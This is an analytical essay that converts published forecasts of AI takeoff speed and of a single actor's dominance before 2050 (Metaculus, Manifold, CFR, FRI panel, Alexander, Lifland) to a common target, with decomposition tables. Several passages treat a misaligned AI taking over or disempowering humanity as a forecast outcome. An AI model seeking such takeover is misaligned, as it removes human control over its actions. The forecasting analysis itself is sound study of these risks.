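In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives medians of 4 years and 10 years for two kinds of superhuman AI. The 10-year forecast is for an AI that, if invented in 2030 and given laboratories and factories, could produce the technology of 2130 by 2031. Quoting only one of these medians would make Alexander seem to expect either a fairly quick takeoff or a slow one.

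The best endpoint for dominance depends on who the dominant actor is. A misaligned AI could take over once it passes Alexander's point of no return. He thinks that point could come before full superintelligence if AI becomes extremely persuasive, or much later if AI has to spread through the economy first. A state would need a large enough advantage to overcome other states' weapons, and none of the five intervals ends at that point.

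The Metaculus forecast starts from the easier of the site's two tests for AGI. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 date for that test puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before users expect the first "general" AI, which must be able to assemble a model car. Either many users think superintelligence could arrive before such an AI, or the people answering the different questions disagree.

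Adding medians can also give a date that is too early. Lifland's median dates were 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts in nearly everything, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years, not three. Both the coder's arrival and the time that follows could take much longer than their medians, and the chance of these long delays makes the median date for the expert-level AI later.

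The Metaculus distribution has an especially long tail. In July 2025, users gave a 12% chance that the interval would exceed 600 months, or fifty years. The user casens (2021) posted the question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. The median forecast has fluctuated but fallen overall, from 42 months in November 2024 to 30 in July 2025, 33 in October 2025 and 28 in October 2026.

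Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, covers a stage before most of these intervals. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it divided AI research and development into many tasks and estimated the distance from AI that can automate 20% of them to AI that can automate all of them. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends roughly where Alexander's begins. Davidson measured the distance in "effective compute". METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the increase in computing power that the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. Converting this distance into years requires a prediction of how fast computing power and methods will improve. With Davidson's original settings, the model put AGI in 2040. Computing power and methods have since improved faster than he expected, and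 with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

#### What would make takeoff fast

The AI Futures Project's model shows why a single forecaster can take both a one-year and a ten-year takeoff seriously. After AI has automated coding, the speed of progress depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. AI with better taste finds ways to make software more efficient, which lets the company build AI with still better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to make up for this, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes less time than the one before.

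In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model, with Lifland's median settings and research taste as the only thing improving, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, we calculate that ten doublings would take 13 months at the older ratio and almost nine years at the newer one. The nine-year figure is too long for a real takeoff, because companies would also be adding chips. The doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as much as in the older model.

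In the model, going from an automated coder to superintelligence has a 26% chance of taking less than a year and a 43% chance of taking less than three. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Newer evidence on takeoff speed points in both directions. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Partly because of the group's work, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. But in the same update, the AI Futures Project began to count the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

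AI already speeds up programming, though people disagree about how much. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast in September 2025 and 4 times as fast in April 2026. Employees may exaggerate, and the two surveys were not fully comparable. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 times.

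Faster programming speeds up AI research by a smaller factor. Lifland recalls that in the model, even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast, because a company has limited computing power for experiments. The speed-up also fades as the easiest discoveries run out. *AI 2027* overlooked this at first, and correcting it was one reason its dates for automated coding became later.

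A forecasting question from METR sets a clearer test of whether progress has accelerated. For two years before 2029, AI would have to make as much progress every four months as it made per year between 2018 and 2024. We calculate that a seven-month lead would then shrink to about two and a half months if the leader found only 10% of its ideas itself. With the same acceleration, the lead would stay at seven months if every project kept all its research secret.

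#### Conditions hidden in the speed forecasts

Some of these forecasts depend on further conditions. Alexander's gaps are conditional on there being no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no internationally agreed pause. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. The project hadn't settled this before, and some of its forecasters had been leaving out government intervention even though its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for it.

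Alexander estimates a 40% chance of a pause, which could greatly reduce the 25% chance that AI surpasses the top human geniuses within a year of AGI. That chance would fall to 15% if every pause prevented so fast a transition, but would stay at 25% if pauses came too late to affect it.

Takeoff speed may also depend on when AGI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoff tends to be faster when coding is automated early. Among simulations in which coding is automated in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo is unsure about this pattern, because if AGI comes late, companies will have built up far more computing power and takeoff could be extremely fast.

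### What the expert panel's scenarios measure

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts seems to offer another source of weights. Its three scenarios for AI in 2030 were slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

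The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had answered a different question: "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique by an EA Forum user, quotes this wording. The institute later corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

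The expected share of the panel that chooses an answer can be very different from the probability that most of the panel chooses it. One expert might be certain that AI in 2030 will be so uneven that 23% of the panel calls progress rapid. Another might give a 23% chance that everyone calls it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect a share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress. We calculate that an expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose it.

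The scenarios describe how capable AI is at the end of 2030, so even a real probability for the rapid scenario would not be a probability of fast takeoff. Steady progress from an early start could reach the same point as a sudden jump, and AI could also progress slowly until 2030 and take off in 2035. According to the critique, even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so a panellist who expects much less than that can only choose slow progress as the nearest match.

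#### Risks under slow and rapid progress

The panel's ninth survey used the scenarios in a better way. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked what would happen if progress was slow and what would happen if it was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years:

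| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If the risk in the moderate scenario falls between the risks in the other two, the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 is between 1% and 5%, however likely each scenario is. This range is rough because it comes from group medians. The fivefold gap between the other two scenarios may not be entirely due to speed, since they could also differ in other ways, such as how much governments regulate AI.

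The survey also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. By the panel's classification, only China and Russia are now, and the median expert expected little change overall. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four will be. Of the reported questions, this one comes closest to addressing dominance, but it concerns power within countries, and a world with four authoritarian states that could all resist one another would still be multipolar.

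The same design would suit a question about dominance. Each panellist could estimate the chance of a unipolar outcome before 2050 under slow, moderate and rapid progress, and then the chance of each scenario. The institute could combine each person's answers into an unconditional estimate and publish the median of these estimates, which avoids multiplying one group median by another. The scenarios would need to specify the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and to include the possibility that AI does not reach superintelligence before 2050. It would also help to ask how far ahead the leader will be, since Kokotajlo's correction shows that rapid progress may not be enough for dominance without a lead.

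### Two forecasters who disagree only about speed

Suppose two people agree that dominance has a 60% chance after a fast takeoff and a 15% chance after a slow one. (We invented both figures.) The first thinks a fast takeoff has a 70% chance, and the second thinks it has a 20% chance. Using the law of total probability, their overall estimates are

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%

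The first estimate is almost twice the second, although both use the same assumptions about what each kind of takeoff would lead to. Evidence about research taste or the supply of chips might bring them closer, but an argument about military power or government control of companies would not.

A third forecaster could also reach 24% while disagreeing with the second on every assumption. If she gives a fast takeoff a 70% chance, and dominance a 30% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a slow one, her total is 21% + 3% = 24%. She agrees with the first forecaster about the chance of a fast takeoff, but is much more doubtful than either of them that one would lead to dominance.

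The next table keeps the 60% and 15% but replaces the invented 70% and 20% with the chance, based on published forecasts, that each interval will be shorter than three years, which we count as "fast". We estimated the starred figures from the published quartiles by assuming that probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between them.

| Interval | Chance of less than three years | Resulting chance of dominance |
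|---|---|---|
| Lifland: automated coder to superintelligence | 60% | 42% |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI to superintelligence | 54%* | 39% |
| Alexander: AGI to smarter than top geniuses | 45%* | 35% |
| Alexander: AGI to a century of technology in a year | 31%* | 29% |
| Alexander: AGI to the point of no return | 25% | 26% |

Alexander's own answers give estimates from 26% to 35%, depending on where takeoff ends. Alexander and Lifland also differ partly because they measure takeoff from different starting points, and an AI that can replace programmers may arrive well before one that can do 90% of knowledge work.

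The definition of "fast" has to be the same in every part of the calculation. Lifland gives a 30% chance of a takeoff under one year and a 60% chance of one under three. Suppose dominance has a 70% chance if takeoff lasts less than a year, 40% if it lasts one to three years and 15% if it lasts longer. The overall chance of dominance is then 39%, and the average chance for takeoffs under three years is 55%. Someone who combined that 55% with the 30% chance of a takeoff under *one* year, and used 15% for all other takeoffs, would get 27% while accepting both of Lifland's estimates.

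Takeoff might not be over by the 2050 deadline, so we also need to estimate the chance that it will be. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Assuming the length of takeoff doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, we calculate a 44% to 53% chance that AI able to produce a century of technology in a year will exist before 2050. (We used 2027, 2031 and 2039 as typical dates for the first three quarters of the probability, and the range comes from trying different dates for the last quarter.) Alexander's figures exclude international pauses and nuclear wars, which would probably lower this chance.

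If the first two forecasters' figures applied only to the half of futures in which takeoff finishes in time, and nobody could dominate in the other half, their unconditional estimates would fall to about 23% and 12%. They would also need to reconsider the 70% and 20%, because fast takeoffs are more likely than slow ones to finish before 2050 and so make up a larger share of the futures that meet the deadline than of all futures.

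## Estimates that state no condition

A forecast can depend on an assumption that it doesn't state. Metaculus has a question on whether transformative AI will result in a singleton, and Manifold has a market on whether one superintelligence will outgrow every government. Neither includes instructions for what to answer if such AI never arrives. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Answering that question requires no assumption about AGI or takeoff, but the 46% of experts who expected "concentration" were not forecasting dominance.

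### The Metaculus singleton question

The median forecast on Metaculus was 50% in October 2024 and had not changed by February 2025, when 54 people had answered. It had fallen to 33% by November 2025, when 59 people had answered.

With so few forecasters, a few new or revised answers can move the result a long way. When 51 people had answered, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 21% to 85%. When 54 had answered, it ran from 17% to 74%. At that point a quarter of the group put the chance of a singleton at 17% or lower and another quarter put it at 74% or higher, so the median of 50% reflected a split more than a shared view.

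Forecasters can change their answers until 1 January 2035, but the question resolves fifteen years later. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, they won't be able to revise their answers in light of what it is like.

To convert the 33%, we need the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2050. We start with forecasts for AGI as a stand-in. As before, we take the October 2026 dates on Metaculus to imply about a 95% chance of AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters put the chance at about 40%. The table shows our calculations for both forecasts, and for the dates that Metaculus users gave in June 2026.

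| Source of the arrival dates | Chance of arrival before 2050 | Singleton before 2050, from the 50% forecast | Singleton before 2050, from the 33% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 95% | 48% | 31% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 88% | 44% | 29% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 40% | 20% | 13% |

In June the median date for AGI on Metaculus was February 2033, more than two years later than in October. Using the October date instead of the June one adds only two points to the converted forecast, because AGI was already very likely to arrive before 2050. Using the superforecasters' dates instead of Metaculus's cuts the converted forecast by more than half.

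Two other questions support a figure of around 90% for Metaculus users. In October 2025 they gave a 5% chance of yes to Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), which also requires that no major global conflict occurs. Some futures without AGI will contain such a conflict, so the chance of reaching 2050 without AGI must be at least 5%. If half of them do, it is 10%. In early 2025 the 220 forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which uses scenarios listed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gave 12% to "AI-Fizzle", in which AI progress stalls fairly soon.

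However, AGI is an imperfect stand-in for transformative AI. If the rule that Jacob Pfau quoted applies to this question, transformative AI has to raise economic growth to 20–30% a year. Metaculus users give only a 25% chance that growth will exceed 11.6% five years after AGI. Under that rule, AGI could exist for years before transformative AI does, so the 95% is too high. For someone who gives transformative AI a 25% chance by 2050, the 33% becomes 8%.

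Some forecasters may have already allowed for the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive, in which case their answers need no conversion. We can test how plausible that is by dividing their estimate by the chance of arrival. If that chance is 95%, an unconditional 33% implies a 35% chance of a singleton once transformative AI exists, which is hardly different. If it is 40%, the implied chance is 83%. The ambiguity therefore matters much more for people who don't expect transformative AI soon.

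The question also leaves open whether humanity is still in charge. In the five-worlds forecast, users gave 18.1% to "Paperclipalypse", in which AI causes human extinction or something similar. Our working assumption, adopted earlier, is that a third of those catastrophes would leave a single AI system dominant. They would then account for 6 of the 31 percentage points in the first row of the table. The broad count, which includes these takeovers, would be 31%, and the narrow count, which excludes them, would be about 25%. With the superforecasters' dates and the same proportion of takeovers, the counts would be 13% and 11%. These figures assume that forecasters counted an AI takeover as a singleton. Under Pfau's rule they might not have, because it is unclear what "world output" would mean after a takeover.

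### A market that needs a superintelligence

The Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64% in December 2025. It comes from a list of "big questions" by Jacy Anthis, and its full claim is that one superintelligence will have no equal for long enough to "become more powerful than any single government".

In the comments, Anthis reduced this to the order of three events: someone creates the first superintelligence, it becomes more powerful than any single government, and someone creates a second superintelligence. The answer is yes if the second event comes before the third, and no if several superintelligences exist and none has become a singleton in this sense.

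A commenter objected that several superintelligences might exist before any of them was general enough to rule, because they could specialise, with one excelling in a hundred fields and another in a mostly different set. Anthis replied that excelling in one field isn't enough and that a superintelligence must also be an AGI, since otherwise many existing AI systems would have to be exempted from the definition. But Anthis accepted that specialisation affects the odds.

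None of the three events can be checked before a superintelligence exists, so the market can't resolve as "yes" without one. The market's description doesn't cover what happens if there is still none when it closes in 2300. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* does cover this kind of case. It resolves as "N/A", which cancels the bets, if no AGI has met its criteria by 2050, so its price is explicitly conditional on AGI. Traders in Anthis's market have to guess how it would resolve without a superintelligence. If they expect it to resolve as "no", and think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence never comes, then 64% overall means 71% if it does come.

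The larger adjustment comes from moving the deadline from 2300 to 2050. Metaculus users' forecasts of when weak AGI will arrive, and how long superintelligence will take after that, imply roughly an 80% chance of superintelligence before 2050. We estimated this from the October 2026 quartiles and the 12% chance, given in July 2025, that the wait between the two will exceed fifty years. If the 64% applies equally to early and late arrivals, the chance of a "yes" before 2050 is 51%. If we replace the 80% with the superforecasters' 40% chance of AGI, it is at most about 26%.

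These figures are closer to the broad count than the narrow one, because the market would resolve as "yes" whether the superintelligence served a government, served everyone or disempowered humanity. They also estimate an easier event than dominance, since an AI system more powerful than the United States government might still lose to all the world's governments acting together. The market would still resolve as "yes" if a second superintelligence appeared a year later and restored the balance of power. But it misses some cases of dominance, and would resolve as "no" if a state built three superintelligences at once and used them to overpower everyone else.

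#### How much the 64% is worth

In December 2025 the price rested on very little trading, apparently 18 traders and 321 units of play money in all, at a time when Manifold was offering newcomers 1,000 units. The market had shown the same price and amounts in April 2025, so there is no sign that anybody traded during those eight months, although AI changed a great deal in that time.

Prices in a busy market carry information because people who think a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Suppose a trader believes the true chance is 50%. A share that pays 100 if the answer is no costs 36, and she thinks it is worth 50, so she expects to gain 39%. That is about 1.4% a year if the market resolves in 2050, but 0.1% a year if it resolves in 2300, long after her death. In a market this small, her own bet would also move the price and shrink the gain. She could sell sooner if the price moved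 her way and other people were trading.

The description of Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* says that 2050 and 2150 are both "too late for profit-seeking bets". That market gave 7% to Paperclipalypse, against the 18.1% on Metaculus. The Manifold version runs a hundred years longer, so its figure for extinction should be higher. Evidently the two groups disagree, or Manifold's traders saw no point in betting on their own extinction.

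The 64% isn't Anthis's own estimate either. The market's creator wanted rules under which Anthis would be willing to bet, and Manifold labels Anthis's comments as coming from someone who had bet "yes". That suggests Anthis thought the chance was higher than the price at the time. With so few bets, one trader's opinion can account for much of the price, so we treat the 64% as the view of a few interested people at some point before April 2025.

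### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mostly from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Only 237 respondents answered every section. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that 46% expect continued concentration of AI capabilities by 2035 and 54% expect them to spread.

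The survey contains no implicit condition about AGI. Its questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines "frontier AI" as the leading edge of what is technically possible at any given moment, so experts can answer equally easily whether they expect AI to stall next year or reach superintelligence by 2030.

The question asks how many actors can build frontier systems, not whether one will dominate. Respondents moved a slider between two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. Two or three rivals at the frontier would normally make a multipolar world. Yet someone who expected one country to pull ahead of all the rest could only choose the same end as someone who expected a stable balance between the United States and China. The survey adds to the confusion by using the name "Contested Hegemony" for a future in which capability is concentrated and governments follow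 competing rules.

The 46% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. We calculate that the respondents' average probability of concentration could be anywhere from 23% to 73% if everyone on the concentrated side of the slider thinks concentration more likely than not and everyone on the other side thinks it less likely than not. The average would be near 23% if the first group thought the chance was barely above half and the second was certain that concentration wouldn't happen. It could also fall outside this range, because a position on the slider isn't a probability. A respondent who was sure that eight or ten actors would reach the frontier might reasonably have placed the slider a quarter of the way along, and would then have counted among the 46%.

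Only 10% of respondents placed the slider between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the two camps hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that more data, more computing power and larger models will keep improving AI reliably, so only a few actors will be able to afford frontier models. The other expects better algorithms or chips to make frontier models small and cheap. A leader is harder to catch when catching up is expensive, but neither view establishes who leads or by how much.

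The result also depends on who replied. Among respondents aged 65 or over, 32% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The figure for the two younger groups combined is 57%. The overall figure is only 46% because 41% of the people who gave their age were 65 or older. Brandt and Segal say that CFR wanted expert expectations, not a representative sample, so we have no particular reason to treat either 46% or 57% as the view of "experts".

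#### The question that mentions dominance

A later question comes much closer to the subject. CFR asked which description best fits the most likely frontier AI landscape in 2035, and offered these answers:

- a US–China duopoly with a substantial gap over everyone else
- a US–China duopoly with several near-peer competitors
- genuine multipolarity, with five or more actors at or near the frontier
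- US dominance, with China significantly behind
- Chinese dominance, with the United States significantly behind
- something else

Brandt and Segal don't say in their write-up how many people chose each answer. Even if they did, the shares would not be probabilities of dominance, because respondents had to pick the most likely landscape. An expert who gives a duopoly 40% and US dominance 35% would choose the duopoly, and the survey would not record the 35%. If 20% of respondents chose US dominance from the six answers, we calculate that the group's average probability for it could be anything from just over 3% to just under 60%.

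"Dominance" is also a weak standard here, because it requires only that a country's main rival has fallen significantly behind in building AI. The United States could meet it for years while China kept its nuclear weapons, its factories and its ability to refuse American demands.

The survey also covered possible routes to a unipolar outcome. More than 60% of respondents thought a government takeover of a leading laboratory would concentrate AI capabilities, and 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would. More surprisingly, 43% expected a binding international treaty to do so. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, in which agreements limited the number of states with the weapons. A treaty with an enforcement agency strong enough to overrule its members could create a singleton by consent. But more than 80% of respondents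 put the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below the midpoint of the scale, so most do not seem to expect such a treaty by then.

Respondents were more inclined to see power moving to companies. Brandt and Segal report that 75% expect non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70% expect frontier AI laboratories to gain the most among those actors. An AI company can gain a lot of leverage without coming close to dominance, so these results are compatible with the low figures that Metaculus users give for company rule.

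We don't convert any of these results to the common target. The survey has the advantage of assuming almost nothing about AI, but we can't calculate the chance that there will be one leader from the share of people who expect two or three.

### Why Metaculus gives 33% for a singleton and 6% for a company

In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 33% chance of a singleton and a 6% chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. A few outliers don't explain the difference. In late 2024, when the medians were 50% for a singleton and 7% for a company, the middle half of forecasts started at 17% for a singleton and ran from 2% to 16% for a company, so the two ranges did not overlap.

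Forecasters answering the company question must assume that humanity survives, but those answering the singleton question need not. This difference explains none of the gap between the two forecasts, because dropping the assumption would move them slightly further apart. Even with the 18.1% chance of Paperclipalypse, the company forecast would fall only from 6% to 4.9%.

The time allowed matters much more, partly because the clocks start at different moments. The company has five years from the arrival of AGI, when the economy may look much as it does now. Under the rule Pfau quoted, the singleton has five years from the arrival of AI that makes the economy grow by 20–30% a year. Consider a company that captures every bit of economic growth and takes over nothing that already exists. We calculate its share of world output after five years:

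| Growth of the world economy | Share of output produced by five years of growth |
|---|---|
| 7.4% a year (median forecast for five years after AGI) | 30% |
| 11.6% a year (upper quartile of that forecast) | 42% |
| 20% a year | 60% |
| 30% a year | 73% |

At the growth rates Metaculus users expect after AGI, even a company with a monopoly on all new output would stay below half of the world economy unless it also displaced existing businesses. At 20% growth or more, an AI system responsible for all the growth would pass half within five years. A forecaster could therefore think a company is unlikely to dominate and a singleton is likely to, while expecting the race between AI developers to go the same way in both cases.

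The final deadlines also differ, since the singleton question resolves in 2050 and the company question in 2036. When we extended the 6% to 2050 earlier, we got about 5% if a company must win within five years of AGI, and 18% if its yearly chances never decline. The singleton forecast, converted with the same Metaculus dates, is 31%. That leaves between 13 and 26 percentage points for singletons that are not companies.

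Several kinds of actor could account for that gap. By the calculation above, about 6 points could come from AI systems that take over for themselves. A state could dominate through a national project or by seizing a company's AI. Under Pfau's rule, a widely used AI model could also qualify even if no one ruled through it, including a freely available model that no company owned. Many forecasters may have read only the title, which contrasts a singleton with a multipolar world, and answered based on their own understanding of those terms.

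The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because Metaculus doesn't show which forecasters answered both questions or how much of their "yes" probability they assigned to each kind of actor. A version of the company question with a 2050 deadline would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in deadlines. If its median were close to 18%, the deadlines would account for about half of the gap. If it stayed near 6%, nearly all of the gap would have to come from states, AI systems and differences in what the two questions count as domination.

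## The estimates side by side after conversion

The table converts the forecasts from the earlier sections to the common target, the unconditional chance of a unipolar outcome before 2050. We calculated every figure in the last two columns. Their ranges come from varying the inputs in the fifth column and don't include doubt about the original forecast. A blank cell means we can't convert the event.

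| Source | Stated figure | Event and deadline | Condition | Inputs for the conversion | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | 17% | One nation dominates and humanity keeps its power; no deadline | None, though the author thinks superintelligence is almost certain | 75–94% chance that the world settles into an outcome before 2050; 58% chance of catastrophe | 13–16% | 27–34% |
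| Metaculus, singleton | 33% | Transformative AI results in a singleton; 2050 | Transformative AI arrives (unstated) | 40–95% chance of AGI before 2050; 18% chance of catastrophe | 11–25% | 13–31% |
| Manifold, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* | 64% | One superintelligence outgrows every single government; 2300 | A superintelligence arrives (unstated) | 40–80% chance of superintelligence before 2050; 0–10% chance that it never arrives; 7% chance of catastrophe | 25–55% | 26–57% |
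| Estimate for a soft takeoff, 2019 | 30% | One project or AI system is able to take over; no deadline | Takeoff is slow | 40% chance of a slow takeoff; chance of dominance after a fast one unknown | 0–72% | 0–72% |
| Metaculus, company and economy | 6% | One AI company dominates the world economy five years after AGI; 2036 | AGI arrives in time and causes no extinction | | | |
| will_aldred, company and military | 6% | An AI company is a military power five years after AGI; 2036 | The same | | | |
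| Brandt and Segal | 46% of experts | Two or three actors can build frontier AI; 2035 | None | | | |

The first three rows use our working assumption that a third of catastrophes leave one AI system dominant. Because that share is uncertain, the essay's broad count could be anywhere from 13% to 70%. The Metaculus range comes almost entirely from uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. If forecasters had already allowed for the chance that transformative AI never arrives, their 33% would need no conversion and would be the broad count whatever the date of AGI.

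The 30% estimate assumes a soft takeoff. We have no matching estimate for a fast takeoff, so we can convert it only to a range of 0% to 72%. Lifland's forecast gives takeoff a 60% chance of lasting less than three years, so we gave a soft takeoff the remaining 40%. If dominance were certain after a fast takeoff, the total would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 100% = 72%. The lower bound is zero because a slow takeoff might not finish before 2050 and a fast one might never lead to dominance. This range rules out very little, and the estimate's author has since rejected the main argument for the 30%.

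The two forecasts about companies leave out dominance by states and AI systems. We can't even use the forecast of economic domination as a minimum for the common target, because a company that dominated the economy might still have to obey a government. The survey's 46% is the share of experts who expect an oligopoly of AI developers, not a probability.

### Dividing a gap between the event and the forecasters' opinions

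Banks often need to explain why two forecasts differ. A bank's forecast of its loan losses may change from one year to the next because it holds different loans, expects a different economy, uses a new model or has revised its managers' adjustments. Usually several of these change at once. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts separate the effects. They start with last year's inputs, replace one with this year's value, rerun the forecast, and attribute the change in the result to that input. They then replace the next one. This procedure is called a walk, and the changes attributed to the inputs always add up to the whole difference between the two forecasts.

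Deadlines and conditions explain almost none of the 16-point gap between the essay's 17% and the 33% for a singleton on Metaculus. The essay has no deadline and its author expects superintelligence to arrive, while Metaculus asks its users what follows if transformative AI arrives. Both figures therefore describe roughly what happens once the decisive kind of AI exists.

That leaves the event and the forecasters' opinions. The essay's figure is a narrow count, and we again treat the Metaculus figure as a broad one. Each group's estimate for each event is then:

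| Whose opinion | Narrow count, no deadline | Broad count, no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's author | 17% | 36% |
| Metaculus users | 27% | 33% |

The 17% and the 33% are the published figures, and the 36% is the essay's broad count from earlier. We calculated the 27% by taking the 33% and subtracting a third of the 18% chance that Metaculus users gave to an AI catastrophe.

Changing the event first raises the estimate by 19 points, from 17% to 36%. Replacing the author's opinions with those of Metaculus users then lowers it by 3 points, to 33%. If we change the opinions first, the estimate rises by 10 points, from 17% to 27%, and changing the event then adds the remaining 6.

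The results differ because counting AI takeovers adds more to the estimate of someone who expects many catastrophes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives the general rule for two factors, which is that the two orders agree only if the interaction is zero. The interaction is the part of the change that appears only when both factors change. Here it is 33 − 36 − 27 + 17 = −13 points, and each order assigns all −13 points to the factor that changes last.

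#### Averaging the two orders

Neither order is more natural, so one solution is to average them. The event then accounts for (19 + 6) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points and opinion for (−3 + 10) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points, which again add up to 16. With two factors, averaging always splits the interaction equally between them.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who cooperated. Each person receives the average amount they would add by joining, across all the orders in which the group could assemble. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) applied the idea to statistics such as measures of inequality. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for economic models and lists four properties that no other method combines: the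 parts add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never affects the result gets zero, and the parts scale in proportion to the outcome.

These properties make the average a consistent way to divide a gap, but it can hide the fact that the two estimates being averaged have opposite signs. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in data on intensive care patients. In one subset, men's hospital mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's, and the paper estimates how much of this gap came from differences in the patients' condition on admission. With women as the reference group, these differences raised men's mortality by 2.1 points. With men as the reference group, they lowered it by 0.7 points, although that result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Changing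 the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part of the gap in 27 of 139 subsets under simple linear regression, and in 76 under the most complex model tested.

Quintero and colleagues object that averaging two parts with opposite signs hides the disagreement between them, and they advise reporting both directions. Our comparison has the same problem. Metaculus users think dominance is 10 points more likely than the essay's author does if humanity has to keep its power, and 3 points less likely if AI takeovers count too. The average of +3.5 is less useful than these two figures because it suggests that Metaculus users think dominance is slightly more likely.

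### A gap that also involves a condition and a deadline

Manifold's 64% is 31 points above the 33% on Metaculus, but the Manifold market runs to 2300 and the Metaculus question to 2050. The Metaculus figure also assumes that transformative AI arrives. If Manifold traders expect the market to resolve "no" without a superintelligence, their 64% already accounts for the chance that none arrives.

We treat the two events as the same, so any difference in what the two groups mean by a singleton will look like a difference of opinion. We also assume the same timeline for both groups, with a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2300 and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2050. We used both figures in the previous section, where we divided the market's 64% by 90% to get a 71% chance of a singleton once superintelligence exists.

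| Chance of a singleton once superintelligence exists | By 2300, no condition | By 2050, no condition | If superintelligence arrives by 2300 | If superintelligence arrives by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (Manifold) | 64% | 57% | 71% | 71% |
| 33% (Metaculus) | 30% | 26% | 33% | 33% |

The 26% is lower than the 31% in the comparison table because there we used the 95% chance of AGI before 2050, and here we use the 80% chance of superintelligence. We also assume the chance of a singleton is the same for early and late arrivals, so the deadline doesn't affect the last two columns.

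To get from Manifold's 64% to Metaculus's 33%, we have to change the opinion, the deadline and the condition. We can do this in six orders:

| Order of the changes | Opinion | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, deadline, condition | −34.3 | −3.3 | +6.6 |
| Opinion, condition, deadline | −34.3 | 0 | +3.3 |
| Deadline, opinion, condition | −30.5 | −7.1 | +6.6 |
| Deadline, condition, opinion | −38.1 | −7.1 | +14.2 |
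| Condition, opinion, deadline | −38.1 | 0 | +7.1 |
| Condition, deadline, opinion | −38.1 | 0 | +7.1 |
| Average | −35.6 | −2.9 | +7.5 |

Every row adds up to −31 points. Someone who reported only one order could attribute 3 or 14 points to the condition, and 7 or none to the deadline, depending on which order they chose.

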